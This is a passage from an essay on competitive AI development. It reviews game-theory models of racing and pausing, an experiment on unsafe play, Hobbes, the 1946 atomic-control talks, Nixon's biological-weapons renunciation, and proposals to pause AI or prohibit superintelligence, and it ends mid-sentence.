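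The paper is also relevant to the charge that people use safety rules to disguise their own interests. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm may support industry-wide rules because they bind its competitors too, which relieves the pressure on it to sacrifice safety. Its support would then be self-interested, but the rules would still serve their stated purpose. A policy of limiting the number of competitors deserves more suspicion because it would benefit the leading firms even if it did nothing for safety.

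In an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) reached a different conclusion about the number of rivals. Polborn assumes that every firm ends up with a product, that looser restrictions make the product more competitive, and that the loosest restrictions chosen by any firm determine the risk for all. Under these assumptions, adding competitors to a two-firm race makes the firms less reckless, if they don't value winning too highly compared with surviving. This is because a slightly more powerful product is less likely to decide who wins when there are many rivals. In the formula for the gain from loosening restrictions, the term that depends on the number of firms falls from 0.25 with two firms to 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten.

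This model contains the purest version of the claim that restraint makes no difference. A firm that is more careful than its least careful rival reduces its own chance of winning without reducing the risk. The firm that most wants to win determines how much restraint the group can sustain. Even so, several levels of restraint may be stable, and Polborn notes that firms might naturally settle on the best of them. He also finds that if a small advantage is decisive enough, all the firms abandon restraint, however little they value winning.

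### Firms that would stop if their rivals did

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would back a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and ask why coordination is so hard.

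In one model, two firms advance a technology until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. Any further advance risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, a firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. If the risk is high, it prefers to stop, but only if its rival does too.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither races beyond a certain level of technology. Past that level, a firm left racing alone would want to stop too, so its rival, knowing this, can safely stop first. If the firms detect a stop too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. The firms also need to trust each other. If each thinks it likely enough that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, they race to disaster in every equilibrium (stable combination of strategies). With intermediate trust, they may stop immediately or never. Faster detection can then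 do harm at first, because it gives each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same economists, presents a second model, in which firms can slow down and speed up again. It studies pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety research can keep up. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and firms risk disaster only when the most capable AI is ahead of it. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, safety research advances half as fast as the firms can, and the disaster rate is constant whenever AI is ahead. Then both firms earn more by pacing together than by racing forever if that rate exceeds 5% a year.

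Each firm must also resist pulling ahead, which would raise its profits at its rival's expense. At low levels of risk, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. At intermediate levels both are possible, and at high levels only pacing is an equilibrium. Faster progress in safety research and greater patience favour pacing. Secrecy works against it, because a firm that can hide what it has built may gain a larger lead before its rival responds.

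These results contradict premise 3 of the realist argument, the claim that a standard of restraint cannot direct competitors under no common authority. The firms in this model care only about profit and have no government above them, yet they can keep to a safe pace when the risk is high. Fudenberg and Koh add that pacing would be even easier if firms cared about harm to society. But both firms in the model know how large the risk is. Real developers disagree about it, and one that thinks the risk is low will see a reason to race.

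### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 choices by 338 of them. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, both companies chose between safe development, which moved a company 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

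Two safe players earned 1 unit each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If two players chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

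The average earnings of players who never changed their strategy can be worked out from these rules:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, unsafe development earned players more than safe development, even when both chose it. At 60% and 90%, two safe players would have earned far more than two unsafe ones, but participants still chose unsafe development more than half the time.

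Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would act more safely at 90% than at 60%. They found no difference. Participants' taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members were more reckless than those in the other two groups by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect.

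The rival's previous move mattered more. Participants who had played safe in the previous round had about 1.9 times the odds of playing unsafe next if their rival had just played unsafe. In the analysis planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds ratio is only about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

The evidence for the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players chose safely, being one step further ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in the other. In simpler analyses, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more reckless, perhaps because recklessness had put them ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they hadn't planned these analyses and that the results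 don't establish causes.

Since every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show whether competition itself made people act less safely. Competition didn't make safety impossible, because everyone could choose to play safe in every round. But safe play was rewarded less, and players who chose it against an unsafe rival usually lost the prize.

Even a player who cut corners only once in a nine-round race and then stayed safe would beat an entirely safe rival by half a step. The chance of a setback would be only 10%, even in the riskiest group. Always playing safe is therefore never stable in the researchers' model of the game. At the highest risk, the only stable strategy of the four they compare is to start safe and then copy the rival. This works partly because a player who stays just behind an unsafe rival can't suffer a setback in the game, whereas a real AI disaster could also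 harm those who lost the race.

### When a cost becomes an impossibility

A realist might reply that markets remove careful developers even if each one is free to be careful. They would argue that investors and staff move to whoever is winning, much as players in the evolutionary models copy whoever earns more. If so, the companies at the frontier will tend to be the careless ones, which is a reason to doubt that voluntary standards will be enough. But this argument is about developers as a group, and a particular developer may still be able to comply, at least for a while.

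How long a developer can wait depends on its finances, which these models leave out. Suppose a developer has $12 billion in cash and spends $1 billion a month more than it earns, so its cash will last twelve months. Waiting three months for better safeguards would cost $3 billion, which is painful but possible. It can't wait eighteen months unless it raises money or cuts its spending, though postponing a large training run would itself save some. If rivals take enough of its customers to double its monthly losses, its cash will last only six months. A claim that a developer *cannot* comply therefore depends on the length of the wait, and its accounts can show whether the claim is true.

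## Atomic energy control in 1946 and biological weapons in 1969

A developer that is able to wait may still ask why it should if it has no reason to expect its rivals to wait too. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic answer in *Leviathan* (1651), and realists have borrowed from him ever since. He thought that people in this position need not be the first to hold back, but that they were not free to do whatever they liked.

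States have faced the same problem with new weapons. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs, but on terms that the Soviet Union refused. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons without asking for anything in return.

### Hobbes on promises without a common power

Hobbes imagined people living without a government, in what he called the state of nature. They are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. Nobody can rely on being left alone, so the safest course is often to attack first. Hobbes called this condition war even when nobody is fighting, and compared it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower.

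Hobbes thought people could reason their way out by following rules he called laws of nature. They should seek peace as far as they can hope to achieve it, but may use every advantage of war if they can't. They should give up their right to do as they please if others do too, and they should keep their agreements.

According to Hobbes, these laws always bind *in foro interno*, or in conscience, so people must sincerely want them to take effect. They bind *in foro externo*, or in conduct, only where people are secure enough in expecting others to keep them. Someone who kept his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others". In assurance-game terms, Hobbes thought that without a common power, others are too unlikely to cooperate to justify going first.

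Hobbes would therefore excuse a developer from waiting alone if its rivals would ruin it. But he would say the training standard still directs the developer to work for conditions in which everyone could wait. He asked for an "unfeigned and constant endeavour", and he thought that anyone who has enough security and still refuses to keep the laws is seeking war. He also thought fear could release people from an agreement only if it came from some new fact, because a danger that did not stop them from promising does not excuse them from performing. So a developer that joined a pact knowing its rivals were likely to race could not later leave for that reason.

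Hobbes also replied to a character he called the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever he would benefit. The reply covers cases in which the other side has already done its part or some power can enforce the agreement. Hobbes argued that an act likely to ruin the person who does it is unreasonable, even if that person happens to escape ruin. Nobody can survive the state of nature without allies, and people who think it reasonable to deceive their allies can keep them only if the allies misjudge them. This reply is weaker against someone who can hide a breach for years, or who becomes too strong to need allies.

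Beitz (1999), in *Political Theory and International Relations*, doubts that states are in Hobbes's state of nature. The comparison requires that states be the only actors, that they have roughly equal power, that they can run their internal affairs independently, and that they can't expect one another to keep rules without a superior to enforce them. Beitz denies all four. For example, states keep many rules about trade, post and diplomacy without a world police force. He also argues that if some states are much stronger than others, the strong ones may be able to work, without undue risk, towards conditions that make restraint safe, and may have a duty to do so.

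Beitz also questions whether states have the same moral excuse as people. Hobbes excuses people because their lives are at stake, but people often survive a change of borders or government. A government that appeals to national survival therefore has a strong case when it is protecting lives and a weaker one when it is protecting only territory or economic interests. Hobbes himself thought rivalry between states causes less misery than rivalry between individuals, because armed states protect their subjects' work.

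### From the Acheson-Lilienthal plan to the Baruch Plan

At the start of 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how its officials and scientists tried to prevent an arms race. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led a committee on the problem. A group of consultants under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer finished drawing up the committee's plan in March.

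The consultants thought that inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity with a military use. Countries could still have nuclear power stations, using fuel from the authority. The authority would spread its own plants across several countries, so that no country would gain a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. This addressed Hobbes's problem by limiting what a state could lose by trusting the others. But the plan also relied on the consultants' mistaken belief that the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb.

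President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American proposal to the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch gave private industry a larger role, called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, and wanted to remove the Security Council veto in atomic matters. He presented his proposal on 14 June 1946, and five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a very different plan.

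| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bombs | Handed over in the last stage | Handed over in the last stage, with a survey of Soviet resources first | Destroyed within three months |
| Control | Authority owns mines and dangerous plants | Authority owns dangerous plants and licenses or inspects the rest | Two UN committees under the Security Council |
| Violations | No special penalties | Swift punishment, with no veto | Penalties under each state's own law, with the veto kept |

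In the final vote that December, ten countries supported the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Observers understood the abstentions as a veto.

### Sequence, inspection and the veto

The order of the steps in Baruch's plan favoured the United States. The Soviet Union would have disclosed its uranium deposits and atomic facilities while the Americans still had their bombs. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and its scientific progress, and that his government wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. If the talks then failed, the Soviet Union could not make its disclosures secret again. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, since the United States had to disarm before anyone could be confident that the Soviet Union wasn't building a bomb.

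Better timing could not have solved the problem of inspection. Inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret bomb programme would also have learned where to attack Soviet facilities. Stalin opposed foreign inspections in any case. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

The Security Council veto attracted more attention than it deserved. Baruch treated its removal as essential, but Wallace and Acheson saw that removing it would hardly matter. If a great power broke the treaty, the other countries would be free to respond, by going to war if necessary, whatever the Council decided. Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

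Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan failed for several reasons, any one of which would probably have been enough. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, and that the Soviet Union was years behind. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Stalin had committed himself to building one, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

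These facts support the realist's view that a struggle for power can make an ideal plan fail. But neither government was making the unfeigned endeavour that Hobbes considered its duty. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope of international control and was negotiating for propaganda, and the Soviet Union was doing much the same. Hobbes would not have required the United States to disarm first, but he would not have excused it for offering terms that it would have refused in the Soviet position.

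The United States probably would not have secured an agreement by pausing bomb production during the talks, given the evidence about Stalin. Beitz's argument about strong states still suggests that it should have tried, because it could have resumed production if the Soviet Union did not respond.

### What Zaidi and Dafoe conclude for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe do not think the episode shows that radical plans are useless. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have been hard to imagine before the war, yet much of it became official American policy within months. The recent war and fear of the bomb had made politicians willing to consider a wider range of policies. Support from realists was also possible, and may have been essential. Secretary of State Byrnes had been a hawk but came to favour cooperation when he found that the bomb wasn't helping him negotiate with the Soviet Union.

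They also warn that supporters can be insincere, that secrecy distorts policy, and that even discussing cooperation can reveal technical information or weaken a country's bargaining position. People who propose treaties on superintelligence will need to make joining safe as well as explain why everyone would benefit.

Several differences make AI harder to control. Private companies lead its development, it already has great economic value, and monitoring it is harder than detecting nuclear tests or tracking uranium. Once a country can reliably retaliate against a nuclear attack, more warheads add little, but AI has no obvious point at which a larger lead stops being useful. But Zaidi and Dafoe thought that the great powers' interests were less opposed in 2021 than in 1946, and that they knew more about each other. They also caution that the 1946 attempt is a single case, and that one large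 shock could have changed its outcome.

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers mostly draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan, though some have revived the idea of international control for AI. The philosopher Toby Ord rejects postponing safety work until powerful AI is close, because secrets from the American and British bomb projects leaked despite strict security. Rivals would probably be close behind by then, leaving the leader little time for safety work.

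### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stockpile, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. It would continue only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce.

Nixon gave moral reasons, including that biological weapons could have uncontrollable effects. He called the decision an initiative toward peace and warned that humanity already held too many "seeds of its own destruction". The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) likewise presents the decision as an important moral legacy.

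Power (2003), in *Hypocrisy about biological weapons*, is more sceptical. He describes the announcement as Nixon's sop to the public while under attack over the Vietnam War, and reports that Nixon privately saw little military use for the weapons. Giving them up did not leave the country defenceless, since it could still answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. The decision might even have benefited the United States. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, argued that it was not in the country's interest to pioneer a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy.

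Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons is the best evidence that military value influenced his decision. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which put the new policy into effect, separated chemical warfare from biological research. The United States promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first, but it kept a stockpile to deter others. It also continued to use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. If moral horror alone had driven the decision, Nixon would have had a strong reason to give up nerve gas too.

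But biological weapons had some value to the armed forces. American military doctrine gave them a role in deterring and answering biological attacks, and the Nixon Foundation reports that scientists had developed a usable missile warhead in 1967. The government had also kept the programme going for years without carefully examining its purpose. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon said there had been no comprehensive review for more than 15 years. Members of Congress had been pressing the administration to clarify its policy.

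Moral concern and self-interest therefore probably worked together. Public and congressional concern helped to prompt the review, and the review made it clearer how little the country would lose by giving up the weapons. The realist can fairly reply that the United States gave up a weapon it could do without. Still, the example weakens the claim that moral standards have no influence on competitors. Competitors can overestimate what they would lose by restraining themselves, and a moral standard can lead them to check.

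### The convention and the Soviet programme

According to the State Department, the Nixon administration hoped that the renunciation would help win Senate approval for the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons, and for a new convention on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Nixon's decision had removed one obstacle to the convention, since the United States was no longer asking other countries to give up weapons that it kept.

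The biological convention created no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The atomic treaty Baruch proposed had included extensive inspections, and he had insisted that it allow no veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

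Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet agency Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a cover for a hidden programme. The United States had destroyed weapons, but it gave the Soviet Union no way to check that it wasn't making more. Inspection would have been difficult in any case, because factories can use similar equipment to grow microbes for vaccines and for weapons.

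The Soviet violation strongly supports the realist and shows the limits of Hobbes's reply to the Foole, since the Soviet Union deceived its treaty partners for years and remained a member of the international community. Even so, the betrayal did not make the American renunciation a mistake, because the United States did not depend on biological weapons for its security and could survive being cheated. In 1946, by contrast, many officials feared that a secret atomic programme would put the country in mortal danger. Acting first is much easier to justify when a rival's cheating would do limited damage.

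A developer can use the same test. It may lose little by publishing a safety method even if its rivals publish nothing, so that step may be reasonable without any assurance. Stopping training for a year may need inspections or a shorter trial period, because the developer may lose its lead for good if a rival secretly continues.

### How a leader in AI could reassure its rivals

During the American monopoly on atomic bombs, some American generals and writers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build its own. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a similar danger, that a rival might attack the United States to stop it from acquiring AI powerful enough to dominate other countries. They doubt that such dominance would be technically possible, but a rival might fear it and attack anyway.

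They ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI enabled it to. One difficulty is that a penalty that matters today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. Another is that leaders and their aims change. A rival may trust the current president but not the next, or may fear that great power will corrupt either of them.

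Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost that a state could accept to show that it is sincere.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Would it stop an aggressive state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Loss of reputation | Only if the loss exceeds the gain from aggression |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a foreign base | No |
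| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | Only if the lost refund exceeds the gain |

Suppose an aggressive state promises not to dominate its rivals but would gain 100 by doing so. If it loses 60 for breaking the promise, it still comes out 40 ahead, so the promise isn't credible. A penalty of 120 would deter it. If it instead gives up 60 in advance, whatever it does later, domination still leaves it 100 better off than restraint, so it would accept the loss, pretend to be peaceful and wait. Nixon's destruction of the biological stockpile had a similar weakness as a signal, since losing the stockpile would not have stopped the United States from secretly rebuilding it.

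Reputation restrains a state only while it needs other countries. Patell and Guest point out that a dominant state might outgrow the international system, which would make Hobbes's reply to the Foole much weaker. They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make domination difficult or impossible. For instance, AI systems might reliably refuse to help with it. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would also need to know that no secret system lacked the safeguard. A guarantee that carried over to every later system could lock in bad principles along with good ones.

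Patell and Guest recommend combining weaker measures that are available sooner. The United States could keep up regular diplomacy, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. The wording of any law giving Congress that control would matter. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected by the president to last, more than a week. An automated attack might meet neither part of that definition. New rules for AI weapons could also backfire by leading rivals to expect such weapons.

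The more speculative proposals would put something valuable at risk. The United States might keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It might also build weapons that can fire only after an attack, or systems that automatically disable important American assets if it strikes first. Each side would have a reason to make the sensors in these systems give false readings. A limit on where a weapon can operate would be easier to check than a rule about who attacked first, because the weapon would only need to determine its location.

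These measures need not remove all doubt. Suppose a rival would lose 20 units by starting a war now and 100 if the United States later dominated it. It has reason to attack only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20%. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that AI can make domination possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get there first if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use its power aggressively. The combined chance is 12.5%, so the rival does better to wait. If it became certain of the first two points, the chance would rise to 50%, and the United States would have to persuade it that the risk of aggression was below 20%. Reassurance is therefore easier early, while rivals are still uncertain about what AI can do.

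Patell and Guest mainly address governments, but they also suggest that developers add respect for other countries' sovereignty to model specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants its AI to behave. A company could do this without waiting for its rivals, and would lose little if they didn't follow. Foreign governments would still need evidence that the company's models obeyed the rule and that it had not built other models without it.

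## Calls to pause AI or prohibit superintelligence

A company that tells its models to respect other countries' sovereignty gives up very little. Since 2023, campaigners have asked all frontier developers to make a much larger sacrifice and simultaneously stop training more capable models. Critics usually reply that China would keep training them.

### Three proposals

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. It asked developers and outside experts to spend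 the time writing shared safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter did not ask anyone to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on sale. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but the labs did not pause.

In October 2025 the institute issued the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely and keep control of the result, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin 2026), the institute's press release, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The computer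 scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On Russell's reading, the Statement applies the training standard to superintelligence and adds a requirement for public consent.

More than 134,000 people have signed. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have derived that figure from a different question, on which only 5% supported the present lack of regulation.

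Neither text says how anyone would enforce a long halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs. Its main rules are:

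- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Developers need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and may do smaller ones freely.
- Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.
- Governments restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.
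- An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, decides by consensus, and either member can veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body.

The treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in wide use when the draft appeared, took about four times that much compute to train. Sixteen hidden H100s running at full speed would need two years to reach the limit, so anyone cheating would need many more chips, which are harder to hide.

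Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think the treaty would fail without such restrictions. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability level falls threefold each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10²² FLOP what now takes 10²⁴, without needing anyone's approval.

The halt could last decades. Ending it might require a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its technological lead, which makes it hard to dismiss their treaty as a way to protect whoever is ahead. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building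 measures.

### The reply that China will not stop

The best-known case for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his prediction that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, and that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Vice President JD Vance asked in a 2025 interview whether China would pause if the United States did, and worried that Americans would end up subject to Chinese AI.

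The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, gave the same answer to the Statement, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment, and argued that a moratorium by the United States alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China".

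But neither the 2023 letter nor the draft treaty asks the United States to stop alone. Scher and colleagues agree that this would achieve little. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pact between the United States and China without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. The disagreement is over whether the two governments could stop together.

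Individuals also use the argument. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. According to Scher and colleagues, he has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. He has a weaker claim to that excuse than George the chemist because he added a competitor to the race.

### Unwilling and unable

People who call a joint pause infeasible often mean that the two governments will never agree to one. Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, argues that their refusal would not cancel a duty to pause. He accepts that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but argues that people's unwillingness to do something is poor evidence that they can't. For example, he says he will never dance like a chicken during a lecture, although he easily could.

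A realist may answer that some people cannot bring themselves to act well. Estlund imagines Bill, who dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to take it to the kerb. Bill has no phobia or compulsion, and his selfishness is no excuse. It would still be no excuse if everyone in the world were as selfish as he is. Estlund concludes that even if selfishness is part of human nature, it does not refute a principle that asks people to be less selfish.

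Estlund (2011) proposes in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed provided she tried and did not give up. By this test, the American and Chinese governments can probably stop large training runs on their own territory, but it is less certain that they could find every hidden cluster elsewhere.

Neither government can bring about a joint pause alone, however, and Estlund describes a similar problem. A patient will die unless one surgeon, Slice, operates and another, Patch, stitches the wound. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. Both surgeons go golfing, and each would have gone whatever the other did. Slice was right not to cut, since nobody was going to stitch, and Patch had nothing to stitch. Yet the patient seems to have been wronged.

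Estlund calls his solution a plural requirement. Patch must stitch if Slice cuts, and Slice must cut if Patch will stitch. It also ought to be the case that both do their part, but this "ought" is not a duty of either surgeon. The 2023 letter has much the same structure, because it asks all the key actors to pause together. Accepting this structure concedes a lot to the realist, since a lab that knew its rivals would continue could say it had broken no duty of its own. The comparison is imperfect because cutting without stitching makes the patient's death worse, while a leading lab that pauses alone may still gain a few months for safety work.

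Estlund also separates principles from proposals. In the example of Professor Procrastinate, the professor ought to accept a book review and write it, but he will never write it, so perhaps he ought to turn it down. Similarly, a government ought to sign a treaty and keep it, but if it intends to cheat, signing may only mislead the other governments. The principle that governments ought to sign and comply can be true even if they will do neither. A proposal needs to fit their likely conduct, and Estlund calls institutional proposals that ignore how people will behave "worthless". His distinction therefore makes the Statement, read as a principle, easier to defend than the draft treaty, which has to work among governments that may cheat. Scher and colleagues accept that requirement, and most of their treaty concerns inspection and enforcement.

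A realist can accept Estlund's whole argument and still reply that a true demand guides nobody if nobody heeds it. Estlund does not claim otherwise, but he rejects the view that knowledge is worthless without practical use, citing higher mathematics and cosmology as counterexamples. He thinks a person who cares about justice needs to understand what it requires, even if no society will ever achieve it. This reasoning supports using the prohibition as a standard for judging governments, but it gives little help to an official who must decide what to do while a rival is racing.

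### Hard and soft constraints

An official needs to know which obstacles could change. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* sorts them into hard and soft constraints, as Silva (2019) explains in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, rule an outcome out, while soft constraints, such as economic conditions, institutions and culture, only make it less likely, and people can overcome them.

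On this account, other people's motives count as soft constraints, but one's own do not. The United States can therefore treat China's unwillingness as an obstacle to a joint pause, and China can do the same with American unwillingness, but neither can cite its own. If an American official says that a pause is infeasible because the United States would never accept one, the official is describing the country's own choice rather than a constraint on it.

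A leader might answer that signing would end their career. Silva considers an American senator who could vote for a fairer healthcare bill but would probably lose the next election as a result. The vote is still feasible, because the risk affects the senator's willingness to cast it.

*Justice and Feasibility* (Gilabert, 2017) is more critical of Estlund. Gilabert thinks Bill is merely unlikely to make the effort, and that people with phobias, a case Estlund sets aside, are better examples of people who cannot bring themselves to act. Gilabert argues that someone who truly cannot form an intention cannot act on it either. This weakens Estlund's general thesis but does little to excuse governments, whose reluctance looks more like Bill's than like a phobia.

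Feasibility also comes in degrees. Gilabert describes strikers who can ask for a raise of 20%, which they will probably not get, or 10%, which they probably will. If they are very poor, they may do better to ask for 10%. The same applies to treaties. Suppose a full prohibition would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points but has a 2% chance of success, while a limited agreement on inspections would cut it by 1 point and has a 40% chance. Campaigning for the prohibition would cut the risk by 0.2 points on average, and campaigning for inspections would cut it by 0.4. If inspections, once agreed, also created a 10% chance of a full prohibition later, campaigning for them would cut the risk by 0.76 points on average.

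That later chance is the reason for what Gilabert calls dynamic duties, which are duties to expand what one will be able to do. He imagines Celeste, a gifted party leader who fears that long tenure will corrupt her. She may be right to step down in favour of someone less talented, but she should also work to change the party rules that make corruption likely. A government that cannot yet trust its rival might likewise have a duty to pay for research on chip monitoring and to keep talks going. Hobbes asked for a similar endeavour, and Gilabert adds a way to choose among the steps, which is to compare how much each would raise the chance of later success.

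Silva discusses David Wiens's objection that even soft constraints set firm limits, because money, time and political effort are finite and reforms that are possible separately may be impossible together. Silva replies that the limits depend on who is acting. A campaign group may have to choose between pressing for a treaty and pressing for domestic laws, while a president needs far less effort to open negotiations.

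American and Chinese officials have taken some small steps of this kind. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a world organization for AI cooperation. None of these steps limited anyone's training runs, and cooperation on AI can mean sharing the technology as well as restraining it. But they are difficult to reconcile with the claim that China will not discuss the dangers at all.

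### A game in which stopping pays

Roussel and colleagues try to meet the realist without appealing to duty. Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that care only about their own interests. Each chooses once between racing and pausing:

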